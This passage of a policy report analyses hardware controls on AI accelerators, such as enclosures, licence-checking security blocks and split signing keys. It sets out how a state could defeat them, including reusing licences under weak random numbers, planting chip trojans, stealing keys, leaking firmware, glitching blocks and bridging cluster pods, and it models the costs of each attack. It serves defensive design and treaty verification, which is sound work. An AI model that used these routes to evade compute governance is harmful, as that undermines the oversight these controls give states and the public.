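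The customers had these machines in their own buildings, and many kept buying them for decades. The case is the clearest public proof that a state can weaken a security product for many buyers at once. Few people had to know about the operation, and when the agencies took over the company, only one member of its new board knew that the CIA was involved.

The Soviet Union and China, however, never bought from Crypto because they suspected its links to the West. From 1993, Swiss intelligence learned about the company's owners and its weak machines. It then collected technical information so that it could break the encryption itself, according to *The case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the summary of a Swiss parliamentary report. Other states may therefore learn to exploit a weakness that one state plants.

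An AI treaty would probably include the governments that were most suspicious of Crypto AG, and they would want to examine any shared design closely. We can learn little about physical attacks from the case, because the agencies never needed to open a customer's machine.

### Research on security chips

The best public evidence about physical attacks comes from other Snowden documents, which The Intercept published in March 2015. They include summaries of talks at an annual CIA-sponsored conference. In a 2010 talk, researchers reported attacking trusted platform modules, small chips that store keys for PCs, from five manufacturers by measuring the chips' power use. They said they had also extracted a key from radio emissions while the chip was still on its motherboard, and that they had an unpublished attack that needed only one measurement.

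The researchers acknowledged that most of these methods were already public. The talk suggests that in 2010 government researchers were somewhat ahead of universities at attacking small chips through side channels, but none of the chips was inside a tamper-respondent enclosure.

In another project, researchers tried to extract a key that Apple had built into every A4 processor. With the key, they could have decrypted the phone's start-up firmware and searched it for flaws to exploit on every device with that processor. The published documents don't reveal whether they succeeded. But the plan shows why even a state that wants to unlock thousands of devices might put great effort into opening one.

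Governments can also know less than outsiders expect. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock a dead gunman's iPhone 5C, then dropped the case after an outside company sold it a method. The FBI's director had said that copying the phone's memory chip wouldn't work. Six months later Skorobogatov, the Cambridge researcher, showed that it worked, using less than $100 of parts. A government's best experts don't always work for the agency that needs them, though the FBI is not an intelligence service and the 5C had no Secure Enclave.

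### Getting round the enclosure without opening it

A state that wants to remove a restriction from its accelerators has several options that leave the enclosure closed.

| Route | What the state does | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened design | Steers a shared design towards a flaw it knows about | Every device built to the design |
| Altered chips | Gets a factory to add or change circuits | A whole production run, or selected chips |
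| Diversion | Takes accelerators before anyone fits the enclosure | Only the ones it takes |
| Stolen keys | Copies the keys that sign licences or firmware | Every device that trusts those keys |
| Firmware flaw | Finds a bug that software can exploit | Every device running that firmware |

Petrie and Aarne add that a state might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, or secretly connect clusters that are supposed to be separate.

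Ansari worries more about states attacking the supply chain than about their laboratories. Petrie and Aarne don't rank the routes, but they warn that flaws a state introduces during design or manufacture may be "highly difficult to confidently protect against". These routes could matter more than physical attack because all of them except diversion can unlock another device at almost no extra cost.

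A very small change to a chip might be enough to compromise it. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Georg Becker and colleagues, describes how a factory could sabotage a random number generator by changing only the impurities in some of its transistors. The generator's 128-bit numbers would still pass standard randomness tests, but might contain only 32 bits of real randomness.

Petrie's off-switch shows how weak random numbers could defeat a hardware control. It places thousands of small circuits across an accelerator. Each circuit generates a random number and stops working unless an authority sends back a licence signed for that number. With 128 random bits, the same number practically never comes up twice, so old licences are useless. With 32 random bits, only about 4.3 billion numbers are possible. Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators with 1,000 of these circuits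 each, and every circuit gets two licences a day. The state would collect 200 million licences a day, and after 100 days it would have one for about 99% of the possible numbers. It could then reuse them indefinitely without touching the enclosure.

Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and including some circuits that don't use random numbers. Both would make this attack much harder.

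A government might still have reasons to prefer physical attack. To corrupt a design or factory, it would need access to the right people and would have to act before the devices are made, perhaps years before it decides to break a treaty. TSMC in Taiwan makes most leading AI chips, so China would probably find it harder than the United States to alter them. If every party uses the same design, a rival that discovers a planted flaw can also use it to unlock its own accelerators.

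Key theft doesn't have to happen so early, and states have done it before. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used software signed with keys belonging to two Taiwanese chip companies. Maneki mentions the Walker spy ring, a group of former US Navy personnel who passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1985 and reportedly helped it read more than a million encrypted naval messages.

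Firmware flaws are easier to fix than flaws in a chip, but the owner has to install the fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could require a minimum firmware version. If licences last three months, the owner has up to three months to exploit a known flaw. If the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check, they never have to install the fix.

### Open designs and random checks

Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor to make planted flaws easier to find. The accelerator's design would probably stay secret for commercial reasons, so they would treat it as untrusted and route all the accelerator's data through the guarantee processor. Publication would also help attackers, though a state might have stolen the design anyway. Reviewers could still miss a flaw. Evaluators missed the accidental flaw behind the YubiKey attack for 14 years, and a state would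 hide a deliberate one more carefully.

A published design is only useful if the factory follows it. Petrie and Aarne propose comparing the design with scans of randomly chosen chips, and Petrie likewise suggests taking a sample apart and imaging it. If the factory altered every chip, examining one could be enough. If it altered one in 100, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one:

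1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

At $30,000 each, 300 accelerators would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. A sample of small, separate guarantee processors would cost far less.

The inspectors must also recognise the change. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues used software to compare electron-microscope images of four chips with design files that another team had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences. The three they missed were all on the newest chip, made on a 28-nanometre process, and the software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million small circuit blocks. An H100 has far more circuits and much smaller features. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex. Becker's method is harder still to detect because it leaves the shapes of the wires and transistors unchanged.

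Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to depend less on imaging. Designers could build the guarantee processor from an FPGA, whose regular structure is easier to check. They could then arrange the same logic differently on different chips, so a factory wouldn't know which circuits to sabotage. Or they could use three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority of their outputs. That protects against one dishonest manufacturer but gives more companies a chance to disrupt the accelerator.

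Random checks don't help with accelerators that the factory never declares. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator chip would make diversion less useful, because there would be no unrestricted version to take. Otherwise, someone has to count the chips as they leave the factory. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, which makes a registry practical. But a plant could record working chips as defective and divert them. If it made a million accelerators a year and did this with 2% of them, it would divert 20,000, so inspectors would also have to watch the scrap being destroyed.

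### Splitting the keys

Several governments could each hold a signing key, and accelerators would accept a licence or update only if enough of those governments signed it. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can approve a licence. A thief must then steal three keys, but any three governments can block licences by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but it would let any one government shut down everyone's accelerators.

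Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from any one theft. He recommends storing the keys in HSMs behind strong physical security. The governments should probably buy different models, since a software flaw like the one in the Gemalto SafeNet HSM could expose several keys at once. His main design fixes the matching public keys permanently in the chip's circuits, so they are hard to alter, but nobody can replace them after a theft.

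People can defeat this kind of protection without meaning to. In 1984 an NSA chemist asked the man in charge of cipher keys on the USS *Mount Whitney* how he stored them. According to Maneki, the man had taken all the keys out of their tamper-proof canister, and he said the plastic bags the canister came in were good for storing fish bait.

### How AI changes the cost of an attack

Much of the cost of developing an attack is expert time, and AI can now do some of the experts' work. O'Gara and colleagues report that machine-learning methods for analysing side channels have beaten established defences. Software like Puschner's, which helps inspectors find altered circuits, could also help attackers work out which part of a chip to target.

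AI could also threaten the signatures that protect firmware and licences. An attacker who can forge a manufacturer's signature can load altered firmware without opening the enclosure. A large quantum computer could break the signature methods in common use, and Petrie and Aarne think AI could plausibly speed up the development of one. They recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. Petrie also suggests putting several different methods on each chip, so that breaking one wouldn't unlock the whole accelerator.

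AI does less to reduce the cost of laboratory work, because someone still has to get through each enclosure and a mistake still ruins an accelerator. AI is therefore likely to reduce the fixed cost of an attack more than the cost per device, unless it finds a software flaw that makes opening the enclosure unnecessary. It could also help smaller groups catch up with states in skills such as reverse engineering, but not in access to factories or control of customs.

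Designers can also use AI to look for flaws, but they have to find flaws in the circuits before the chips are made. An attacker can keep looking for as long as the chips are in use, with better AI each year.

### What could reveal how capable states are

Governments rarely disclose their methods while the information is still useful. The NSA published Maneki's history 28 years after the technician found the coil. The full story of Crypto AG came out 50 years after the sale, and only because someone leaked the CIA's history. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive in Washington, argued for declassifying the files. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier AI for about three to four years after its successor appears, much less than either delay. Old files could still show whether any intelligence service ever opened an IBM 4758.

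Governments would test enclosures faster than public researchers. Petrie and Aarne think that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether an enclosure can stop a hostile state. A government laboratory could publish how many hours and devices an attack took without explaining the method. But if it announced that an enclosure was secure, rivals would have reason to doubt the claim, since a government that can secretly open an enclosure benefits when others rely on it. Rival governments' own choices may be more informative. If one tests an enclosure and then refuses to trust it with its own secrets, others should treat that as evidence against the enclosure.

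Public bounties avoid some of this secrecy. Raspberry Pi's $20,000 prizes produced four valid attacks on a one-dollar chip within months. An enclosed accelerator would need a much larger prize, because the devices that attackers ruin while practising are far more expensive. The organisers would have to supply the devices or offer several million dollars. An intelligence service would be unlikely to enter, so an unclaimed prize would show only that outsiders couldn't or wouldn't open the enclosure for that money. But if a private team won, designers would have to assume that a state could do the same.

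## How many devices a state must attack one by one

A state that has worked out how to open an enclosure may need to do it once or 100,000 times. The number depends on what the state wants from the accelerators and on what the devices have in common, because the state has to defeat each shared defense only once.

### One device, a few, or thousands

Petrie and Aarne point out that a state might have to open only one device to steal a model's weights. For a large model, one accelerator may not be enough. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need the contents of at least nine. A single accelerator would be enough if it held the key to a stored copy of the whole model.

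A copied attestation key may also let a state falsify only one device's reports. When Chuang and colleagues copied keys from Intel servers, one key was enough to sign a false report. But suppose inspectors expect a daily report from each of 10,000 accelerators, and each accelerator has its own key. If the state signed every report with one copied key, the inspectors would see 10,000 reports from one device and none from the other 9,999. To hide what the whole cluster is doing, the state would have to copy every key.

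Some proposed rules limit the size of a cluster instead of the use of each accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the manufacturer assembles accelerators into fixed pods, and each accelerator can exchange data at high speed only within its pod. In the other, each accelerator checks the identity of the others and connects to a limited number of them, and a regulator can change the limit.

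A state might get round either version by opening a few devices and using them as bridges between pods. In data-parallel training, several groups of accelerators each train a copy of the model on different data and regularly average their gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for the model. A compromised accelerator in each pod could pass these averages to the other pods, so the state would not have to tamper with the rest.

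The bridges could use ordinary network connections. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 3, one set of gradients, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes. The fastest network cards that Petrie and Aarne mention carry 100 gigabytes a second, so one bridge could send the set in about eight seconds, and ten bridges could send it in less than a second. Some newer training methods exchange data much less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a training run that synchronised once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a bridge for the 405-billion-parameter model would need to carry less than half a gigabyte a second. It is still unclear how well such methods work for the largest models.

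Each pod needs at least one bridge, so smaller pods make the attack more expensive. Joining 16,000 accelerators would take only 16 bridges if each pod held 1,000 accelerators, and only 223 if each held 72.

If each accelerator checks the licence for itself, the state has to unlock every accelerator it wants to use individually. Training a large model takes thousands of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 accelerators, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000.

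### What happened to pay-television cards

Even then, one successful attack may be enough to defeat all the accelerators if they depend on the same secret. European satellite broadcasters dealt with such attacks, known as class breaks, for years in the 1990s.

In *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of his textbook, Anderson explains how their systems worked. Each subscriber had a set-top box to unscramble the picture and a smartcard that kept giving it fresh keys. The broadcaster sent the same signal to everyone, so every card had to calculate the same keys from the same master secret.

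Chris Cary, a British pay-TV pirate, had a Canadian company reverse engineer a Sky card for $105,000. If he sold 10,000 forgeries, the reverse engineering cost him about $10 per card. By the middle of 1995 Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Broadcasters issued new cards, and the pirates had clones on sale within months. Replacing the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters didn't want to replace them more than once a year.

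Some people defeated pay-TV encryption without opening a card. One bought a second-hand PC, recovered its deleted files, and found a broadcaster's complete subscriber management system, including the master keys. Others recorded the keys that a genuine card produced during a programme and posted them online, so that anyone who had taped the scrambled broadcast could unscramble it. A licence that worked on every accelerator would have the same weakness, because a state could obtain one and copy it 100,000 times.

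The broadcasters got better at this by building features into the cards that they could activate after a break, and by sending out instructions that genuine cards and forgeries handled differently. Eventually they put secret encryption circuits into the card's processor, which left only a handful of laboratories able to copy it. That worked well against pirates, but a state probably has such a laboratory or could hire one.

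### Giving each device its own secret

If every device has a different secret, opening one reveals nothing about the others. Different secrets also discourage attacks that destroy the chip. A laboratory can read a chip's fuses by stripping it down layer by layer, but Anderson notes in *Tamper Resistance* that destroying a chip to learn a key that no other chip uses is rarely worthwhile.

Devices that receive the same broadcast can't have entirely separate keys. Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, worked out a compromise. Each card holds ten keys, one from each of ten groups of 30. The broadcaster can keep using a card as long as the pirates are missing at least one of its ten keys. If they open 20 cards, the share of genuine cards that the broadcaster has to replace is

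(1 − (1 − 1/30)<sup>20</sup>)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0008

or about eight cards in 10,000. Accelerators that have to share keys with their neighbours could use a similar scheme. But the protection runs out quickly. By the same formula, an attacker who opened 200 devices would know all the keys in about 99% of the rest.

Unique secrets also offer less protection if somebody keeps a list of them. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ hacked the systems that the SIM card maker Gemalto used to load keys onto its cards, and copied the keys of millions of cards. A manufacturer can avoid keeping such a list by letting each chip generate its own private key and export only the matching public key. This slows production, and the chip needs a good source of random numbers.

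One method can work on every device even if each device has its own secret. For example, the add-on boards used to attack the Xbox 360 needed no secret taken from another console. Whether a similar attack on accelerators would be as easy to repeat depends on what it costs to open each additional device.

### Firmware has to leak only once

Unique keys can lose their benefit if they protect something that all the devices share. Encrypting an accelerator's firmware deters tampering because the accelerator loses the firmware if someone breaks its enclosure. But one readable copy of the firmware could replace the lost copy on every accelerator, even if each has a different key. Secure boot might not prevent this, because the copy is genuine and still has the manufacturer's valid signature.

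The risk of a leak by a single employee, which Petrie and Aarne warn about, adds up over time. If 500 people had access to the firmware, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 92%:

1 − 0.999<sup>2,500</sup> ≈ 0.92

After a leak, the state would still have to get into each enclosure and remove the restriction, but it would no longer lose the accelerator if it set off the alarm. It could then use crude, fast methods that would otherwise be too risky. To prevent this, the hostage has to differ from one device to the next, and nobody should be able to recreate it. Calibration constants differ between devices, but they can be recreated. Destroying part of the chip meets both requirements, which is a strong argument for it despite the cost of false alarms.

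### The size of the enclosure

Putting one shell around a whole rack means a state has fewer shells to open. The numbers below are for racks of 72 accelerators.

| Accelerators the state wants | Comparable to | Racks to open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | DeepSeek V3's training run | 29 |
| 10,000 | The smallest theft of computing power that Petrie designs against | 139 |
| 16,000 | Llama 3's training run | 223 |
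| 100,000 | A very large data centre | 1,389 |

If one team needed a month to open a rack, five teams could open 29 racks in about six months. If each of the 2,048 accelerators had its own shell that also took a month to open, the same five teams would need 34 years. The real gap is probably smaller, because a rack likely takes longer to open than a single small shell. But the newest racks contain faster accelerators than DeepSeek used, so a state would need fewer of them for the same training run.

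Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure also has more surface where there could be a flaw. They still think large enclosures would be quicker to design and deploy, because engineers wouldn't have to fit them so closely around a particular accelerator. Protecting the individual chips inside the rack as well would combine some of the advantages of large and small enclosures. The outer shell makes it harder to bring tools near the chips, and an intruder who gets through it still has to defeat the protection on each of the 72 chips.

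### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie goes much further in this direction with his embedded off-switches, the thousands of small circuits that each need a licence signed for a fresh random number. Each circuit, which he calls a security block, has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on. A valid licence increases the allowance, and each operation the block performs uses up one unit. The block stops working when no units are left.

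Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded, and disconnected from the internet.

Each block also does a small job the accelerator needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. The designer can put the transistors for this job right beside those that check the licence, so that anyone who cuts into one set risks damaging the other.

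The blocks are small compared with an accelerator. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

His main attacker, the clandestine project with $1 billion, wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, so it can spend at most $100,000 per chip. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson puts the rent of a focused ion beam (FIB) at about $100 an hour. If the attackers could disable one block an hour, which is optimistic, unlocking a chip with 10,000 blocks would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million, ten times what they can afford. With 1,000 blocks, it would cost $100,000, which they could just afford. The design therefore needs many thousands of blocks to stop this attacker by cost alone,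 and a state could afford to spend more.

The edits would also have to be extremely reliable. If each one succeeded 99.9% of the time, the chance of making 10,000 in a row without an error would be about one in 22,000.

### Whether every block has to fail

A defender usually has to protect everything, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Petrie argues that his design reverses this, because an attacker would have to get past "every single security block" without damaging the chip. But elsewhere in the same paper, he says the attacker would have to disable only a majority of the blocks.

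Accelerators consist of many similar cores, and manufacturers routinely sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off. An attacker could likewise switch off any core where an edit failed. A Blackwell chip has 192 cores, according to Petrie and Aarne, so 10,000 blocks would come to about 52 per core. If each edit had a 99.9% chance of success, the attacker would free about 95% of the cores. For the same labour, the attacker would get a nearly complete accelerator rather than a one-in-22,000 chance of a complete one.

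To prevent this, the designer would have to put many of the blocks on paths that the whole chip uses, so that one failed block makes the whole chip useless. A manufacturing fault in such a block would also ruin the chip, but this should be rare because the blocks take up so little space that only about one fault in 200 would land in them. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path, since an attacker could otherwise write software that uses only unguarded paths.

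This arithmetic doesn't apply to an attack that works on all the blocks at once. If the blocks are identical, a mistake in the licence check is present in all 10,000, and software that exploits it can unlock the whole chip, then every other chip of the same type. An attacker can look for mistakes by having one block reverse engineered. Chinese companies charge about 30 cents a gate for this, according to Anderson, so a 10,000-gate block would cost about $3,000 to reverse engineer. The price would be higher for the newest chips, but it wouldn't depend on the number of copies on the chip.

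Petrie recommends formal verification, which is more practical for a small block than for a whole accelerator. But it helps only if the verified design reaches the factory unchanged. Every block is made from the same design file, so a saboteur who changed it could weaken them all, or add a second public key and issue licences without the authority.

Faults are a less obvious way to attack many blocks together. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to fool thousands of physically separate circuits. But the circuits share a power supply, and the attacker doesn't have to fool them all at once, because a block that has wrongly accepted a licence stays unlocked until its allowance runs out. If each disturbance fooled a random 1% of the blocks and had no other effect, about 1,000 disturbances would be enough to fool nearly all 10,000.

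Petrie suggests checking licences at random times and adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance. The detectors are particularly important because a reset would undo the attacker's earlier successes.

### Whether the blocks are too small

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave room for defences against glitches and side channels, which take up a lot of space in smartcards and payment terminals. The signature circuit alone uses 36,000, leaving 4,000 for everything else.

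Part of this objection doesn't apply to Petrie's main design. Side-channel defences protect secrets, and these blocks contain none, because they check signatures with a public key. The blocks probably do need more room for glitch detectors. But even if each block grew to five times its planned size, 10,000 of them would take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. That would be expensive for a manufacturer, but not prohibitive if a treaty depended on it.

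Ansari also objects that the blocks are exposed across the chip, and prefers an enclosed guarantee processor for international verification. But that processor is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much speed would be lost by passing all the chip's data through it.

A designer can combine a secure enclosure with Petrie's blocks, and Petrie lists enclosures among the defences for them. An enclosure keeps ion beams and lasers away from the chip, but one breach gives access to everything inside. With the blocks, an intruder who breaches the enclosure must still repeat the work thousands of times. Neither defence protects much against a flaw that software can exploit from outside, or against a thief who has the authority's signing keys.

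### Making the blocks different

To deal with shared flaws, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. He sketches three alternatives to the main design, each avoiding something that might fail.

| Type of block | What it relies on | What could defeat all blocks of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random numbers and public-key signatures | Predictable random numbers, or forged signatures |
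| Counter | A stored count of licences, and signatures | Stopping the count, or forged signatures |
| Shared key | Random numbers and a secret key that the authority also holds | A stolen list of keys |
| No cryptography | Random numbers and 10,000 secret bits that the authority also holds | A stolen list of bits |

The counter type records each licence by permanently changing a tiny antifuse, so it never requests the same licence twice. Changing an antifuse takes a high voltage, which Petrie would probably supply from a circuit that several blocks share. He acknowledges that an attacker might disable the supply. Early payphone cards had a similar weakness, because they received the voltage for updating their memory through a separate contact. Callers found that covering this contact with sticky tape stopped the card from deducting units. Manufacturers moved the voltage supply onto the chip,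 but an attacker could still destroy it with a laser.

In the type without cryptography, each licence reveals 50 of the block's secret bits, chosen at random. Petrie expects a block to use about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal up to half of its 10,000 bits. An attacker who had kept every licence would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the rest. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year at one guess a second. This protection is weak by cryptographic standards, but it would still work if someone learned to forge every kind of digital signature.

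Combining types helps only if each important path on the chip has blocks of every type. Otherwise a flaw in one type would unlock part of the chip. If each of the four types had a one-in-five chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all four had one would be one in 625. The flaws wouldn't be fully independent, though. Petrie suggests keeping the same overall architecture and replacing the signature method, so several types might share the circuits that store the allowance and stop the work. A mistake in those circuits would affect every type that shared them.

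Treaty members could each design one type of device. A government that planted a flaw in its own type in order to cheat would still have to defeat the others, which it would not control. But every type can also stop the chip, so adding types would give more governments a chance to sabotage everyone's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne consider that risk for hardware controls in general, and mention hidden faults that a signal or a timer could set off.

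### Making attackers start again

Pay-television companies recovered from class breaks because they had put the secrets in a cheap card that they could replace without replacing the box of expensive electronics. Kuhn concluded that designers of large systems have to plan for such recoveries from the start. An accelerator could have a replaceable security module too. Petrie and Aarne discuss using the network card or the server's management module, both of which technicians can already swap. They warn that an attacker may find it easier to separate such a part from the accelerator than to disable circuits on the main chip.

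A more basic difference is that the old pirate cards depended on the broadcaster's signal and stopped working when it changed its keys, while an accelerator that a state has already freed doesn't depend on anybody's signal. New modules or new designs can therefore protect only the accelerators that the state hasn't opened yet.

Freed accelerators become obsolete. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued, all the chips installed today would provide about 8% of the total in three years. To keep up, a state that had broken one generation would have to break the next, unless the two shared a design. Manufacturers tend to reuse designs that work. The first American DirecTV cards, for example, were based on a Sky card that European pirates had already broken.

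Correcting a flaw in the circuits also takes time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. If correcting a flaw took as long, and the old accelerators then stayed useful for another three or four years, a state that found the flaw could benefit from it for four to eight years.

Varying the chips within a generation works faster. Petrie suggests producing several physical layouts from the same block design, which a manufacturer could spread across different batches. An attacker who edits chips with a focused ion beam would have to map each layout separately, so ten layouts would take ten times the preparation, though the work on each chip would stay the same. An attacker who found a flaw in the logic could still use it against all ten, because only the arrangement of the circuits differs.

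## Estimating what each further device costs to open

Nobody appears to have published what it costs to open even one of the best enclosures, let alone the hundredth or the ten-thousandth. Any figure for the marginal cost per device must therefore come from a model, and it is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. The model can still show which guess affects the estimate most. Certification laboratories have spent years scoring the effort behind physical attacks, so there is some existing practice to draw on.

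### How evaluators score an attack

Many security products go through Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories try to break a product before it gets a certificate. The laboratory rates the easiest attack it can find by its "attack potential", a points score for the effort involved. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes scoring tables for two kinds of hardware. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) covers single chips, and *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers larger products with a protective shell, such as HSMs and payment terminals.

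Both sets of tables give points for time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, sample devices and equipment. The tables for security boxes add points if the attacker needs long access to a device and risks being noticed.

Evaluators score each attack twice. "Identification" covers inventing the attack, proving that it works and writing it up as a step-by-step script. "Exploitation" covers repeating it on another device, assuming a different person follows the script. The two scores correspond roughly to the fixed cost and the marginal cost per device. If the first attacker finds a master key that every device shares, evaluators using the smartcard tables record this class break by giving no points for exploitation.

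The evaluators then add the two scores and compare the total with a threshold. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021) sets similar thresholds for banks' HSMs. The council, which sets standards for the payment-card industry, accepts that enough time and effort can defeat virtually any physical barrier, so it requires a minimum score instead of a guarantee. It also sets a separate minimum for exploitation.

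| Threshold | Total points | Minimum for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA, smartcards, "High" rating | 31 | None |
| ENISA, security boxes, "High" rating | 35 | None |
| PCI SSC, defeating an HSM's tamper response | 26 | 13 |
| PCI SSC, breaking into an HSM to find a key | 35 | 15 |

The HSM thresholds come from version 4 of the rules. PCI SSC published version 5 in May 2026, but manufacturers can still get new approvals under version 4 until the end of June 2027, according to PCI SSC's *Extension of PCI PTS HSM v4 Security Requirements* (2026). PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) set the same thresholds for shop terminals, with 26 points to bug a PIN keypad and 35 to extract a PIN key. Mass-produced equipment can therefore reach a score of 35.

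### Why points are not dollars

Here is how an invented attack on an enclosure would score in the tables for security boxes.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Up to a day | 2 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 5 | One proficient person | 1 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive design details | 3 | Already in the script | 0 |
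| Devices | More than ten functional samples | 10 | One fully working device | 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 5 | Standard | 2 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Total | | 28 | | 9 |

The total is 37, so the device gets the top rating, "High". But once someone has written the script, one moderately skilled person with ordinary tools can open another device in a day, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. If each further device instead took several experts more than a month and several kinds of bespoke equipment, it would cost over $100,000 to open. The total would then be 53, and the rating would still be "High".

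A minimum for exploitation helps with this problem. Nine points would be below both of the payment industry's minimums, although PCI SSC defines its points in separate tables, so the comparison is only approximate.

The scales also stop well short of what a state can do. For security boxes, the longest time band starts at a month, which ENISA counts as 180 working hours. An attack that takes one engineer seven weeks therefore gets the same five points as one that takes a team of 200 two years. Under the smartcard tables, an attack counts as impractical if developing it takes 2,000 samples or repeating it takes 500, even when the manufacturer makes millions of cards. A state with 100,000 accelerators could ruin 2,000 of them and still have 98% left.

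Equipment is also a poor guide to cost. The smartcard tables sort tools mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. ENISA warns that these prices are not the cost of an attack. An attacker who buys a €250,000 tool and uses it on 10,000 devices adds €25 to the cost of each.

The score also depends on who owns the device. An attack that needs a week with a terminal in someone else's shop gets nine points for opportunity alone. A state working in its own laboratory gets none, so a device that scored 35 in the shop would score 26 there and drop from "High" to "Moderate".

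Certification laboratories do not usually measure the marginal cost either. According to ENISA, an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a smartcard. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation score instead of repeating the full attack on another device, and the manufacturer can challenge their estimate before the certificate is issued. Even the confidential reports behind the certificates may therefore contain few measurements of what a repeat attack costs.

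### From one attempt to one working accelerator

A cost model needs four quantities besides the number of devices, N:

- F, the fixed cost of developing the attack
- v, the cost of one attempt, including labour, machine time and materials
- y, the yield (the share of attempts that succeed)
- P, what the attacker loses when an attempt destroys a device

At a yield of 0.8, the attacker needs 1.25 attempts on average for each success. In general it needs 1/y attempts, which cost v/y. One of those attempts succeeds, so the number that fail is 1/y − 1, or (1 − y)/y, and each failure costs P. That gives

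marginal cost = v/y + P(1 − y)/y

average cost = F/N + marginal cost

Suppose F is $200 million, v is $5,000 and P is $40,000. At a yield of 0.8, each success costs $6,250 in attempts and $10,000 in ruined accelerators, so the marginal cost is $16,250.

| Yield | Marginal cost | Average cost, 10,000 devices | Average cost, 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $16,250 | $36,250 | $18,250 |
| 0.5 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $52,000 |
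| 0.2 | $185,000 | $205,000 | $187,000 |

The fixed cost adds $20,000 per device if the state opens 10,000 devices, but only $2,000 if it opens 100,000. Yield has a much larger effect. When it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the marginal cost rises more than elevenfold, to $185,000. Of that, $160,000 pays for the four accelerators that the state ruins for each one it unlocks.

The enclosure's response to an attack therefore matters as much as its ability to detect one. Suppose the enclosure only erases keys, and the attacker has a leaked copy of the firmware that gets the accelerator running again. The attacker then loses almost nothing in a failed attempt, so P is close to zero and the marginal cost at a yield of 0.2 drops from $185,000 to $25,000. But if the attacker succeeds four times out of five, destroying the chip adds only $10,000, so self-destruction is worth its risks mainly when the sensors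 are already good.

The yield covers every step from opening the enclosure to getting the chip running again at full load. If the attacker gets through the enclosure 80% of the time, removes the restriction from 80% of the chips it reaches, and gets 90% of those running again at full load, the overall yield is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%. The marginal cost is then about $38,000. An accelerator that works on the bench but fails after a month in the data centre should count as a failure.

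If one shell encloses a whole rack, the attacker spreads the cost of each attempt over many accelerators but risks losing them all at once. Suppose an attempt on a rack of 72 costs $50,000, ten times as much as an attempt on a single device, and a failure destroys everything inside. At a yield of 0.8, the marginal cost is about $10,900 per accelerator, a third less than with individual shells. But each failure would cost $2.9 million, which might make the attacker work more slowly.

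For a state that can't buy replacements, the number of working accelerators it has left matters more than the price of each one it ruins. If it attacks all 100,000 of its accelerators, 80,000 will still work at a yield of 0.8, but only 20,000 at a yield of 0.2. Money can increase that number only by raising the yield.

### How good the inputs are

The figure of $5,000 per attempt is plausible for a fairly simple job. Hiring a focused ion beam (FIB) costs about $100 an hour according to Anderson, so 40 hours of machine time would cost $4,000. The remaining $1,000 for labour and materials would cover at most ten hours of a technician's time at $100 an hour, so the machine would have to run unattended most of the time.

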